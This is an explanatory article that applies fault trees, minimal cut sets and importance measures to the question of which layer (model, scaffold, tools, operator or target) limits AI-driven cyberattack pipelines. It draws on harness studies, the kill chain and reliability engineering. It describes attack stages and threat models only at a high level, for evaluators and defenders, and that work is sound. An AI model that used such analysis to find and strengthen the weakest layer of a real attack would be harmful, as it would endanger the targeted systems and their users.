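# Fault trees, minimal cut sets and the limiting layer in AI attack pipelines

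## The parts of an AI attack pipeline and what it means for one to be the limit

An AI attack pipeline is the software, people and computers through which an artificial intelligence system could carry out a cyberattack. Its central part is a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more text. The model cannot log in to anything by itself, so other software connects it to tools. A person usually sets the goal, and the computers under attack have their own defences. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyber operations, so it matters which part of the pipeline limits what the whole can do. Fault tree analysis may help identify that part. Reliability engineers use it to trace an unwanted event, such as damage to a reactor core, back to the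 combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

### Layers

The layers of the pipeline are the parts that act: the model, the scaffold, the tools, the human operator and the target environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the harmless example of an agent that books flights. When a traveller asks such an agent for a cheap flight to Lisbon on Friday, the scaffold (the software around the model, often called the harness) sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model returns a line of text requesting a flight search. The scaffold recognises the line, runs the search tool, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the scaffold stops it.

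The traveller is the operator, who chose the goal and may have to approve the payment. The airline's booking system is the target environment, which determines whether the attempt worked. The agent may well say the booking succeeded, but as Anthropic points out, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness. They read the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for coding agents, and found that each had to handle the same seven things, including the loop, memory, permissions and tools. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and one tool, while Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools. They count tools as part of the harness, but for an attack pipeline it helps to treat tools separately, because someone can add or remove a tool without changing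 the loop that calls it.

The line between model and scaffold is easy to see in the code but much harder to see in the agent's behaviour. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The model keeps no memory from one step to the next and receives only the text that the scaffold includes. It can correct a mistake only if the scaffold feeds the error back. If the booking agent picks a Saturday flight, nobody could tell from the ticket whether the model misread "Friday" or the scaffold cut the traveller's first message to save space.

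### Stages

A stage is a step in an attack, whereas a layer is a part of the system that helps carry out those steps. The booking agent also has four stages: searching, comparing, reserving and paying. The model and the scaffold are used in all four, but the payment tool is used only in the last.

Security researchers listed the stages of attacks long before AI agents existed. The best-known list is the cyberattack chain, or kill chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin adapted from US military targeting doctrine in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. In its seven stages, the attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares a malicious file (weaponization), gets it to the target (delivery), triggers it (exploitation), secures a lasting foothold (installation), opens a channel for remote instructions (command and control) and pursues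 their goal, typically stealing data (actions on objectives). The researchers kept the military word "chain" because "any one deficiency will interrupt the entire process".

Hutchins and colleagues wrote for defenders, who can match their defences to the stages and see which stages have none. One of their examples follows three intrusion attempts by the same attackers over seven months. For the second attempt, the attackers changed how they packaged and delivered their malicious file, which got it past defences that had worked before. But they used the same software flaw, and at least one defence elsewhere in the chain stopped every attempt.

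ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, divides attacks much more finely. It sorts what attackers do into tactics, which are the reasons for an action, and techniques, which are ways of carrying it out. "Credential Access", for instance, is the tactic of trying to steal account names and passwords. According to MITRE's October 2026 *Updates*, the current version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for the "Enterprise" domain. Older sources list 14 tactics because they predate MITRE's April 2026 *Updates*, which split Defense Evasion in two.

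Both lists describe what the attacker is trying to achieve but don't specify who or what does it. Stealing a password counts as Credential Access whether a person, a simple script or a language model does it. Hutchins and colleagues assumed a human attacker, writing that an open command channel gives intruders "hands on the keyboard" inside the target, and had no reason to divide the attacker into parts. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) see this as now a shortcoming. They argue that frameworks such as ATT&CK suit human-driven threats but lack the causal structure needed to trace how a particular AI capability makes a particular attack possible.

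Finding the hardest stage therefore doesn't identify the limiting layer. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, defines a bottleneck as a stage that presents significant hurdles for the attacker, judged by time, effort, knowledge and scalability. This definition helps a defender decide where to add protection. But when an AI agent keeps failing at one stage, the model may lack the knowledge, the scaffold may have lost an earlier result, a tool may be missing, the operator may have given poor instructions, or the target may be well defended. One weak layer can also make several stages look hard. For example, a scaffold that handles long histories badly will cause trouble in every late stage, even if those stages would be easy for an agent that started there.

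Developers of ordinary coding agents have the same problem. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers who see an overall benchmark score move by a few percentage points and don't know why.

### The binding constraint

The binding constraint on a pipeline is the layer whose improvement would raise the success of the whole, while improving the other layers would change little. The idea comes from economics, where *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) used it to advise governments that face more problems than they can fix at once. In the paper's model, each distortion in an economy has a multiplier, λ, which measures the direct gain in welfare from reducing that distortion slightly. The most binding constraint is the one with the largest λ, and a constraint with a λ of zero no longer binds. The largest distortion does not always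 have the largest λ. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily and still gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if a lack of demand for investment is holding it back.

The same reasoning applies to the booking agent. Suppose the model picks the right flight 95% of the time, the scaffold keeps the traveller's details intact 60% of the time and the payment tool works 99% of the time. If these failures are independent and a booking needs all three to go well, the agent succeeds in about 56% of cases. A perfect model would raise that to 59%, a perfect payment tool to 57% and a perfect scaffold to 94%. All three are necessary, since removing any one makes booking impossible, but only the scaffold is binding. Once the scaffold is perfect, improving the model offers the largest remaining gain, about five percentage points.

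A necessary part that already works well is not a binding constraint, but it is easy to mistake for one. A fault tree alone does not prevent this mistake, because a cause can belong to a minimal cut set (a smallest combination of causes that is enough to produce an outcome) without being what limits the attacker today. Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues report a similar problem from more than a decade of economic practice in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*. Finance is a necessary input for production, and they found it hard to rule out as the constraint. Similarly, every AI attack needs a model, so the model is always a plausible constraint.

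Zhang and colleagues use the term for agents in a somewhat different sense. Let $B(M,H)$ be the benchmark score of model $M$ under harness $H$. They compare two variances:

$$HV(M) = \mathrm{Var}_H[B(M,H)], \qquad MV(H) = \mathrm{Var}_M[B(M,H)]$$

$HV$ measures how much the score varies across harnesses when the model stays fixed, and $MV$ measures how much it varies across models when the harness stays fixed. According to the "Binding Constraint Thesis", $HV$ is often at least as large as $MV$ on long tasks among leading models of comparable ability. In a test of three models in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks, changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5.

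How much this proves depends on which models and harnesses were compared. Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a public leaderboard and built harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate, so some of the difference was to be expected. The variance across the options tested also doesn't measure how much improving a layer would help. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), another coding benchmark, reports very different results. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. The task is the closest thing in a coding test to the target environment, which suggests that considering only models and scaffolds can miss the layer that matters most.

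The limiting layer can also change over time. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compared coding scores across harnesses. Scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% with the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, perhaps because a harness adds less to a better model.

Which part of a pipeline is the limit also depends on what is measured. Vats and Golev (2026) found in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that changing the scaffold changed the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points. The scaffold could therefore be the limit for an operator on a tight budget but hardly matter to one with plenty of money.

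A pipeline may not always have a single limiting part. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) kept the model fixed, changed the scaffold, and found that the agents solved the same problems in different ways. It concludes that the effects of model and scaffold "are not cleanly separable", because the scaffold restricts which solutions are available and the model determines how well the agent uses them. Hausmann and colleagues allow for such interactions in their equation, where fixing one distortion can make another worse. They still advise pursuing the largest direct effect, because the interactions are usually too hard to work out in advance.

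### Capability evaluations and why the answer matters

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, and how well, under particular conditions. The evaluator sets a task with criteria for success, lets the system attempt it several times and grades the results. In cybersecurity, the tasks range from written questions, through capture-the-flag exercises (security puzzles such as finding hidden information), to simulated computer networks. Anthropic notes that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together.

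A failure in such a test does not show which part was at fault, and the test itself may be flawed. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails a task on all of many attempts, the usual cause is a broken task. In one flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row and a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. An attacker often needs only one success. But Hutchins and colleagues treat every repetition as a liability for the attacker, because it gives defenders another chance to recognise the tools. How many attempts an attacker gets depends partly on the target.

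The limiting layer determines what a company should test and restrict when deciding whether to release a model. If the model is the limit, a test with little supporting software should reveal most of the danger, and restricting access to the model should reduce it. If the scaffold is the limit, the same test will understate how dangerous the model is when skilled people use it. Restricting the scaffold is also harder, since a working one can be as short as 100 lines.

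Defenders need to know for a similar reason. Rodriguez and colleagues observe that an organisation cannot decide what to buy or change directly from a high score on a reverse-engineering exercise (working out how a program functions without its source code). If the target's own defences stop attacks, maintaining them is more useful than any forecast about the next model.

Evaluators also have to decide how long a result stays valid. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, left agent evaluations out of its best-practice document because they raise further questions, such as scaffold design. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found that a good scaffold can lift a small model above a larger one without a scaffold on reasoning tests. A new scaffold may therefore make a new assessment necessary even when the model hasn't changed, though this is an inference from harmless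 tasks. To make comparisons between models fair, Zhang and colleagues want people who publish scores to disclose the harness, and people who compare models to keep the harness fixed or vary it in a controlled way.

Several kinds of published evidence can help identify the limiting layer. Expert estimates can rank stages by difficulty, but they seldom separate the layers. Experiments that replace one component can point to a layer, at least for the tasks and alternatives tested. Comparing tests of a model alone with tests of a whole system shows how much the surrounding software adds. Records of real attacks also cover the operator and the target, but they rarely show what would have happened with a different model or scaffold.

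## How fault trees and minimal cut sets work

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways one chosen failure can happen. The analyst starts with the failure, works backwards through its immediate causes and their causes, and stops at events simple enough to leave unexplained. The finished diagram is equivalent to a logical formula. Most of the method is simplifying that formula and, where figures exist, putting probabilities into it.

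### Origins

Bell Telephone Laboratories first used fault trees in 1962, in a safety study of the launch control system of the US Minuteman missile (Rausand, 2005). Boeing then improved the technique. Almost ten years later, according to *An introduction to fault tree analysis*, Vesely of the Idaho Nuclear Corporation produced a general theory for calculating how likely or frequent a failure is. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which assessed accident risks at US commercial nuclear power plants, used and extended the method heavily.

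From 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) taught a course on fault tree analysis to more than 200 staff and contractors. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) grew out of that course and became the standard introduction to the subject, well beyond the nuclear industry.

NASA took longer to adopt the method. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recall in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that an estimate early in the Apollo programme put the probability of getting astronauts to the moon and safely back unacceptably low. This result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

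### Building the tree

Before drawing the fault tree, the analyst has to decide what belongs to the system. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a telephone on a desk. The system can be the telephone itself if the problem is that the bell is too quiet, but it has to include the wiring outside if the problem is static on the line. The analyst also sets a limit of resolution, the level of detail at which to stop. For a probability calculation, their handbook advises stopping at components for which failure data exist.

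The event at the top of the tree is called the top event, and its description must specify what happens and when. "Rupture of the pressure tank after the start of pumping" is a good top event, but "tank problems" is too vague to trace to its causes.

For each event, the analyst then asks whether a component failure could account for it. If so, there are up to three possibilities. The component may have broken under conditions it was built for (a primary failure), broken under conditions it was not built for (a secondary failure), or worked properly at the wrong time because another part sent it a wrong signal (a command fault). If no single component could account for the event, the analyst looks for the immediate causes elsewhere in the system. The steps from event to cause should be small, because a large step can skip over a cause.

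Gates join each event to its causes:

- Under an **OR gate**, the event occurs if at least one of the inputs occurs.
- Under an **AND gate**, the event occurs only if all the inputs occur.

*Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers, also describes a voting gate, whose output occurs if at least *k* of its *N* inputs do. For a computer that can survive the loss of one of its three memory units but not two, *k* is 2. The gate is a shorthand, since an OR gate over three AND gates, one for each pair of units, has the same effect.

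Tracing stops at basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. Some of these events could be traced further, but the analyst lacks the information or considers them unimportant. Standard fault trees do not represent the order in which events occur, but an extension called the dynamic fault tree does.

### From the tree to minimal cut sets

To turn a tree into a formula, the analyst treats each event as a variable that is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. By convention, a plus sign stands for "or" and a dot for "and". Vesely and colleagues demonstrate this with a small pumping system, in which two pumps supply a reactor with water through a single valve. The top event is that no water reaches the reactor, and there are three basic events:

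- *A*: pump 1 fails to run
- *B*: pump 2 fails to run
- *C*: the valve fails closed

They start from a needlessly complicated tree, with four intermediate events:

$$\mathrm{Top} = E_1 \cdot E_2, \quad E_1 = A + E_3, \quad E_3 = B + C, \quad E_2 = C + E_4, \quad E_4 = A \cdot B$$

Replacing each intermediate event with its causes leaves only basic events:

$$\mathrm{Top} = (A + B + C)\cdot(C + A \cdot B)$$

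Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms:

$$\mathrm{Top} = A \cdot C + A \cdot A \cdot B + B \cdot C + B \cdot A \cdot B + C \cdot C + C \cdot A \cdot B$$

Two rules of Boolean algebra shorten this. Repeating an event adds nothing, so $C \cdot C$ is just $C$. And if $C$ is enough to cause the top event, then "$A$ and $C$" is not a new way of causing it, so $C$ absorbs every longer term that contains it. What remains is

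$$\mathrm{Top} = C + A \cdot B$$

The reactor gets no water if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail. Each term is a minimal cut set, a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. The pair $\{A, C\}$ is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal, because $C$ alone is enough. The algebra isn't needed for a system with three parts, but in a system with hundreds it finds combinations that are not obvious from the drawings.

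Two analysts may draw different fault trees for the same top event. If the trees are logically equivalent and use the same basic events, they reduce to the same minimal cut sets.

The exact definition uses the structure function, $\phi$. For any set $X$ of basic events that have occurred, $\phi(X)$ is 1 if the top event occurs and 0 if it does not. A set $C$ is a minimal cut set if

$$\phi(C) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C') = 0 \ \text{ for every proper subset } C' \subset C$$

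In a tree that has only AND, OR and voting gates, a further failure can never restore a failed system. Adding failures to a cut set therefore always produces another cut set, so the minimal cut sets describe every way the top event can occur. Trees with a NOT gate lack this property, and Ruijters and Stoelinga warn that such a tree often indicates a modelling error.

The list of minimal cut sets is useful even without probabilities. If a design rule requires that no single failure may disable the system, an engineer only has to check that every set has at least two members. Vesely and colleagues point out that the family car would fail this check, because many single faults can immobilise it. They advise designers to place AND gates as near the top of the tree as possible.

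### Minimal path sets

A minimal path set is a smallest combination of basic events whose absence prevents the top event. The pumping system has two, $\{A, C\}$ and $\{B, C\}$. Water will reach the reactor if the valve is open and either pump 1 or pump 2 is running.

To find the path sets, the analyst builds the dual tree. This means replacing every AND gate with an OR gate and the reverse, and replacing each event with its opposite, so that "pump 1 fails" becomes "pump 1 runs". The minimal cut sets of the dual tree are the minimal path sets of the original. The same result follows from negating the formula. With a prime for "does not occur",

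$$\mathrm{Top}' = (C + A \cdot B)' = C' \cdot (A' + B') = C' \cdot A' + C' \cdot B'$$

Cut sets and path sets contain the same information, but one list can be much more convenient than the other. In *PFL*, a paper on a formal language for querying fault trees, Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2023) use a tree for an oil and gas pipeline. One branch covers a type of corrosion that needs water and at least one of three gases: hydrogen sulfide, oxygen or carbon dioxide. It has three minimal cut sets, each consisting of water and one gas, but only two minimal path sets, one with water alone and one with all three gases. An operator can see directly from the path sets that keeping out water is enough to prevent the corrosion, while keeping out only one or two of the gases may not be.

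### Computing the sets in large trees

The number of cut sets can grow exponentially with the number of gates. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events and 324 gates that had more than 64 million cut sets. Analysts have therefore used computers to find cut sets since the method's early years.

PREP, released in 1970, was the first such program. In one mode it tried each event alone, then every pair, then every group of three, to see which caused the top event. This took far too long for larger combinations. Its other mode simulated random failures, which was faster but could miss some cut sets.

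The MOCUS algorithm replaced PREP in 1972. It automates the substitution shown above, starting with the top event and working down until only basic events are left. If no event appears twice in the tree, the combinations it produces are already minimal. Otherwise it has to discard those that contain a smaller cut set. Other programs work up from the basic events, which usually creates longer intermediate formulas but gives the minimal cut sets of every intermediate event.

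To save time, analysts often tell a program to ignore cut sets above a certain size. The Reactor Safety Study kept only those with one or two events when it calculated the effect of independent failures. Discarding cut sets this way leaves their total probability unknown.

Binary decision diagrams avoid the long list of combinations. Each node of the diagram stands for one basic event and has two branches, one for the case where the event occurs and one for the case where it doesn't. Every route ends in a 1 (the top event occurs) or a 0. For the pumping system, the diagram could begin with the valve:

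1. If the valve has failed, the route ends in 1.
2. If the valve works, the route goes on to pump 1. If pump 1 runs, the route ends in 0.
3. If pump 1 has failed, the route goes on to pump 2 and ends in 1 or 0 depending on whether that pump has failed too.

Each route ending in 1 gives a cut set, made up of the events that occurred along that route. Depending on how the program built the diagram, it may still have to remove cut sets that aren't minimal. Ruijters and Stoelinga report that this is usually faster in practice than manipulating the formula, but the size of the diagram depends on the order of the events. In one of their examples, a small tree gives a diagram with 13 nodes in one order and 9 in another. For large trees, there is no known quick way to check that an order is the best one.

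Grimstad and Morozov (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, say the diagrams are popular because the same diagram also gives the probability of the top event. No two routes can happen at once, so this probability is the sum of the routes' probabilities. If the valve and the two pumps fail independently with probabilities $c$, $a$ and $b$, the probability that no water reaches the reactor is exactly $c + (1-c)ab$.

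### Adding probabilities

Each basic event needs a probability of its own. For most components, Vesely and colleagues assume a constant failure rate $\lambda$ per hour, so that the probability of failing within $t$ hours is

$$q = 1 - e^{-\lambda t} \approx \lambda t$$

The approximation is accurate to within 5% when $q$ is below 0.1. If engineers test a standby component every $\tau$ hours, the probability that it is out of order at a random moment is about $\lambda\tau/2$, because a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. A valve that fails once per million hours and is tested every 720 hours is out of order about 0.04% of the time. For components that fail when switched on rather than over time, the analyst uses a fixed probability of failure per use.

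These figures are rough. According to the handbook, extreme precision in failure rates "is not required (and is not believed!)", and the aim is to get the order of magnitude right.

A minimal cut set causes the top event only if all its members occur. If they are independent, the probability of cut set $k$ is the product of the probabilities of its members:

$$Q_k = \prod_{i \in k} q_i$$

Larger cut sets therefore tend to be much less likely. If every component fails with probability 0.001, a single-event cut set has a probability of one in a thousand, a pair one in a million and a group of three one in a billion. But size is only a rough guide to probability. If the valve in the pumping system failed once in a million cases and each pump once in a hundred, the pair of pumps would be a hundred times as likely to cut off the water as the valve.

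The top event occurs if at least one minimal cut set does. The usual way to estimate its probability is the rare-event approximation, which adds the cut sets together:

$$Q \approx \sum_k Q_k$$

The sum double-counts cases in which two or more cut sets occur together. This hardly matters when failures are rare. Vesely and colleagues put the error at under about 10% if $Q$ is below 0.1, and the error always makes the system look slightly worse than it is.

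The approximation is inaccurate when failures are common. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of ten independent cut sets, each with a probability of 0.1. The sum is 1, which would make failure certain, but the true probability is 0.65. With twenty such sets the sum would be 2, and a probability can't exceed 1.

If no event belongs to more than one cut set, an exact formula is available:

$$Q = 1 - \prod_k (1 - Q_k)$$

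Shared events need more care. Take the computer with three memory units, and suppose that each fails with probability 0.1. It has three cut sets, one for each pair of units, and each pair has a probability of 0.01, so the rare-event approximation gives 0.03. Inclusion-exclusion, which corrects for double counting, subtracts the cases in which two pairs fail together and adds back the case in which all three do:

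$$Q = 3(0.01) - 3(0.001) + 0.001 = 0.028$$

Independence is the riskier assumption, because when it is wrong the calculation usually makes the system look safer than it is. The probability that two events both happen is $P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in a thousand cases. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million cases. If pump 2 always fails when pump 1 does, they fail together once in a thousand. Vesely and colleagues acknowledge common-cause failures, in which several components fail for the same reason, as when an operator miscalibrates every sensor. If a system has no single-event cut sets and its failures depend on each other, they recommend using the calculated figures only to compare designs.

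### The pressure tank

The handbook's best-known example illustrates all these steps with a system small enough to check by hand. An operator starts the process with a push-button switch, S1, and a pump takes 60 seconds to fill a tank. When the tank reaches the right pressure, a pressure switch opens and cuts the current to K2, a relay (an electrically operated switch). K2's contacts then open, and the pump stops. As a backup, a timer relay opens after 60 seconds of continuous power and shuts the system down through another relay, K1.

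The top event is that the tank ruptures after pumping has started. Vesely and colleagues assume that the tank will always burst if the pump runs for more than 60 seconds without a break. The reduced tree has six basic events, with these failure probabilities:

| Symbol | Basic event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| T | The tank itself fails | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| K2 | Relay K2 fails to open | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
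| S | The pressure switch fails to open | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| K1 | Relay K1 fails to open | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| R | The timer relay fails to open | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| S1 | The start switch fails to open | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |

From the top down, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. The tank ruptures ($E_1$) because the tank itself fails or because the pump runs too long ($E_2$): $E_1 = T + E_2$.
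2. The pump runs too long because K2 fails to open or because current keeps flowing to K2 ($E_3$): $E_2 = K2 + E_3$.
3. Current keeps flowing to K2 only if the pressure switch fails to open and there is still current at that switch ($E_4$): $E_3 = S \cdot E_4$.
4. There is still current at the pressure switch because the start switch is stuck or because current comes through K1 ($E_5$): $E_4 = S1 + E_5$.
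5. Current comes through K1 because K1 fails to open or because the timer relay does: $E_5 = K1 + R$.

Substitution gives five minimal cut sets, two with one event and three with two:

$$E_1 = T + K2 + S \cdot S1 + S \cdot K1 + S \cdot R$$

The two single events have probabilities of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ (T) and $3 \times 10^{-5}$ (K2). The pairs are thousands of times less likely than K2, at $1 \times 10^{-8}$ for S·R and $3 \times 10^{-9}$ each for S·S1 and S·K1. The five probabilities add up to $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$, or about one rupture in 29,000 cases. The handbook gives $3.4 \times 10^{-5}$, apparently by mistake, since its percentages fit $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$. K2 accounts for 86% of the total, the tank (T) for 14%, and the pairs for less than 0.1%.

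One improvement is to replace K2 with two relays, so that the pump keeps running only if both fail. If the two failed independently, the probability of a rupture would fall to about $5 \times 10^{-6}$, nearly all of it from failure of the tank itself. Vesely and colleagues think the design has a more serious flaw because it monitors the controls instead of the pressure. They would fit a pressure relief valve and remove the timer.

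They also used the tank as an exercise for students, whose most frequent mistake was to go straight from the rupture to the pressure switch. This misses the failure of K2, which accounts for 86% of the probability of rupture.

The number of cut sets depends on the tree's level of detail. A fuller tree for the same tank, which includes secondary failures and some undeveloped events, has 5 single-event and 24 two-event cut sets. Leaving out the secondary failures reduces these counts to 3 and 10. Counts from two trees are therefore comparable only if the analysts stopped at the same level.

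### Importance measures

An importance measure quantifies how much one basic event affects the probability of the top event. There are several because engineers use them for different purposes. Lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), *Chapter 7* (2021), mention choosing which component to improve, planning maintenance, stocking spare parts, adding redundancy and finding the probable cause of a failure.

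The four most relevant measures compare $Q$, the probability of the top event, with $Q(1_i)$, its probability if event $i$ were certain, and $Q(0_i)$, its probability if event $i$ were impossible.

**Birnbaum importance** is the difference between the two cases:

$$I_B(i) = Q(1_i) - Q(0_i)$$

PTC's *Birnbaum Importance Measure*, a help page for reliability software, explains that Birnbaum importance is also the probability that the rest of the system is in a state where event $i$ decides the outcome. Since $Q = q_i\,Q(1_i) + (1 - q_i)\,Q(0_i)$ for independent events, Birnbaum importance is the rate at which $Q$ changes with $q_i$. That makes it closely related to the multiplier λ that Hausmann and colleagues used for economies.

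**Fussell-Vesely importance** is the share of the top event's probability that comes from cut sets containing event $i$:

$$FV(i) = \frac{\sum_{k \ni i} Q_k}{Q} \approx \frac{Q - Q(0_i)}{Q}$$

**Risk achievement worth** is the factor by which the probability would rise if event $i$ were certain, and **risk reduction worth** is the factor by which it would fall if event $i$ were impossible:

$$RAW(i) = \frac{Q(1_i)}{Q}, \qquad RRW(i) = \frac{Q}{Q(0_i)}$$

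Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, introduced risk reduction worth and risk achievement worth for nuclear plants. The first helps an engineer choose which features to improve, and the second identifies the features that most need maintenance to keep the risk from rising. According to NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, the usual measures in nuclear regulation are Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth, though Birnbaum importance is occasionally used.

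A textbook result that goes back to Birnbaum shows how much the arrangement of a system matters. In a series system, which needs every component to work, the least reliable component has the highest Birnbaum importance. In a parallel system, which needs only one component to work, the most reliable component does. If $p_j$ is the probability that component $j$ works, the formulas are

$$I_B^{\text{series}}(i) = \prod_{j \neq i} p_j, \qquad I_B^{\text{parallel}}(i) = \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - p_j)$$

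The flight-booking agent described earlier was a series system in which the model worked 95% of the time, the scaffold 60% and the payment tool 99%. The Birnbaum importance of the scaffold is 0.95 × 0.99, or 0.94, compared with 0.59 for the model and 0.57 for the tool. The scaffold ranks highest because improving it helps whenever the other two work, which is 94% of the time.

Now suppose three booking services had the same success rates and any one of them was enough. The best service would have an importance of 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.02, and the worst only 0.0005. A component in a parallel system matters only when all the others have failed, which is most likely when the others are weak. These figures compare equal small improvements. Risk reduction worth could not rank the services, because making any one of them perfect would make the whole system perfect.

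None of the components' probabilities appear in the structural version of Birnbaum's measure, which University of Oslo's *STK3405*, a course on risk and reliability, defines as

$$J_B(i) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{x} \left[\phi(1_i, x) - \phi(0_i, x)\right]$$

The sum runs over all $2^{n-1}$ combinations $x$ of working and failed states for the other $n - 1$ components. The result is the fraction of those combinations in which component $i$ decides the outcome. It equals Birnbaum importance when every component fails with probability $1/2$.

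Applied to the pressure tank, with the handbook's probabilities, the formulas give these results:

| Event | Structural | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 (relay) | 0.28 | 1.00 | 86% | 28,600 | 7.0 |
| T (tank) | 0.28 | 1.00 | 14% | 28,600 | 1.17 |
| S (pressure switch) | 0.22 | 0.00016 | 0.05% | 5.6 | 1.0005 |
| R (timer relay) | 0.03 | 0.00010 | 0.03% | 3.9 | 1.0003 |
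| K1 (relay) | 0.03 | 0.00010 | 0.01% | 3.9 | 1.0001 |
| S1 (start switch) | 0.03 | 0.00010 | 0.01% | 3.9 | 1.0001 |

Based on structure alone, the pressure switch is almost as important as K2. It belongs to three of the five cut sets, and in many combinations of component states its failure would determine whether a rupture occurs. Once the probabilities are included, it contributes almost nothing, because it causes a rupture only if another component has also failed, and the chance of that is about one in 6,000.

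Relay K2 and the tank are tied on structural importance, Birnbaum importance and risk achievement worth, since the failure of either is enough to cause a rupture. They differ on the other two measures because K2 is six times as likely to fail. Both parts are equally essential to the design, but an engineer who wants to reduce the present risk should start with K2.

Structural importance can be calculated without failure data, so it stays valid when the data change. But it can't show which component causes most failures today. Measures that use probabilities can, if the probabilities are roughly right. Vesely and colleagues suggest trying a high and a low probability for an uncertain event to see whether the result changes. Making the pressure switch ten times as likely to fail would raise the probability of a rupture by less than half a percent, whereas the same change to K2 would raise it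 almost ninefold. Better data on K2 would therefore be worth collecting, while a rough estimate is enough for the switch.

The measures also leave out the cost of an improvement. A ranking by Birnbaum importance is most useful when every component takes the same effort to improve, which is seldom true. PTC compares a turbine blade with an O-ring, a simple rubber seal. Redesigning the blade for a slight improvement is likely to cost much more than buying a better seal.

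## Applying the method to deliberate attacks and to AI

Security analysts draw almost the same diagrams as reliability engineers, and the logic of cut sets works for attacks as well as accidents. The probabilities are much harder to justify for attacks because an attacker, unlike a failing relay, chooses a target, a method and a moment, and can change all of them after meeting resistance.

### When the top event is an attacker's success

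When the top event of a fault tree is an attacker's success, the basic events are conditions that help the attacker, whereas in an ordinary fault tree they are problems for the system's operators. A minimal cut set is then a list of conditions that together are enough for the attack to succeed, and a minimal path set is a list of conditions a defender has to prevent to stop every version of the attack.

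Changing the top event from failure to success swaps the minimal cut sets and the minimal path sets. The flight-booking agent described earlier books a flight only if its model, scaffold and payment tool all work. If the top event is a failed booking, there are three minimal cut sets with one member each, because any one part can cause the failure. If the top event is a successful booking, there is one minimal cut set containing all three parts, and each part on its own is a minimal path set.

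A list with only one cut set can't show which part is the limit, and neither can structural importance. Each part decides the outcome in one of the four combinations of the other two parts' states, so each scores 1/4, even though the scaffold was the only limit.

If the agent could use either of two scaffolds but had only one model, the model would belong to both cut sets and score 3/4, compared with 1/4 for each scaffold. The model would get the same score even if it never made a mistake.

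### Attack trees

Security analysts use attack trees, which are based on fault trees. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top, and AND and OR gates connect the goal to the ways of reaching it. *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) traces attack trees to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss introduced in 1991. The security researcher Bruce Schneier gave them their present name.

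*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination or arrange for a faulty installation. These are alternatives, so they sit under an OR gate. Overhearing the combination requires the burglar to both listen in and get the owner to say it, so these two steps sit under an AND gate. The analyst marks each leaf (an action at the bottom of the tree) as possible or impossible and works upwards. In Schneier's tree, only cutting the safe open and bribing the owner remain possible.

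An OR gate takes the cost of its cheapest branch, and an AND gate adds the costs of its branches. In one version of the tree, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. Schneier then imagines paying the person who knows the combination enough that a bribe would cost $80,000. This raises the cost of the attack only to $60,000, the price of hiring thugs to make threats instead, so making a bribe cost more than that doesn't help the defender.

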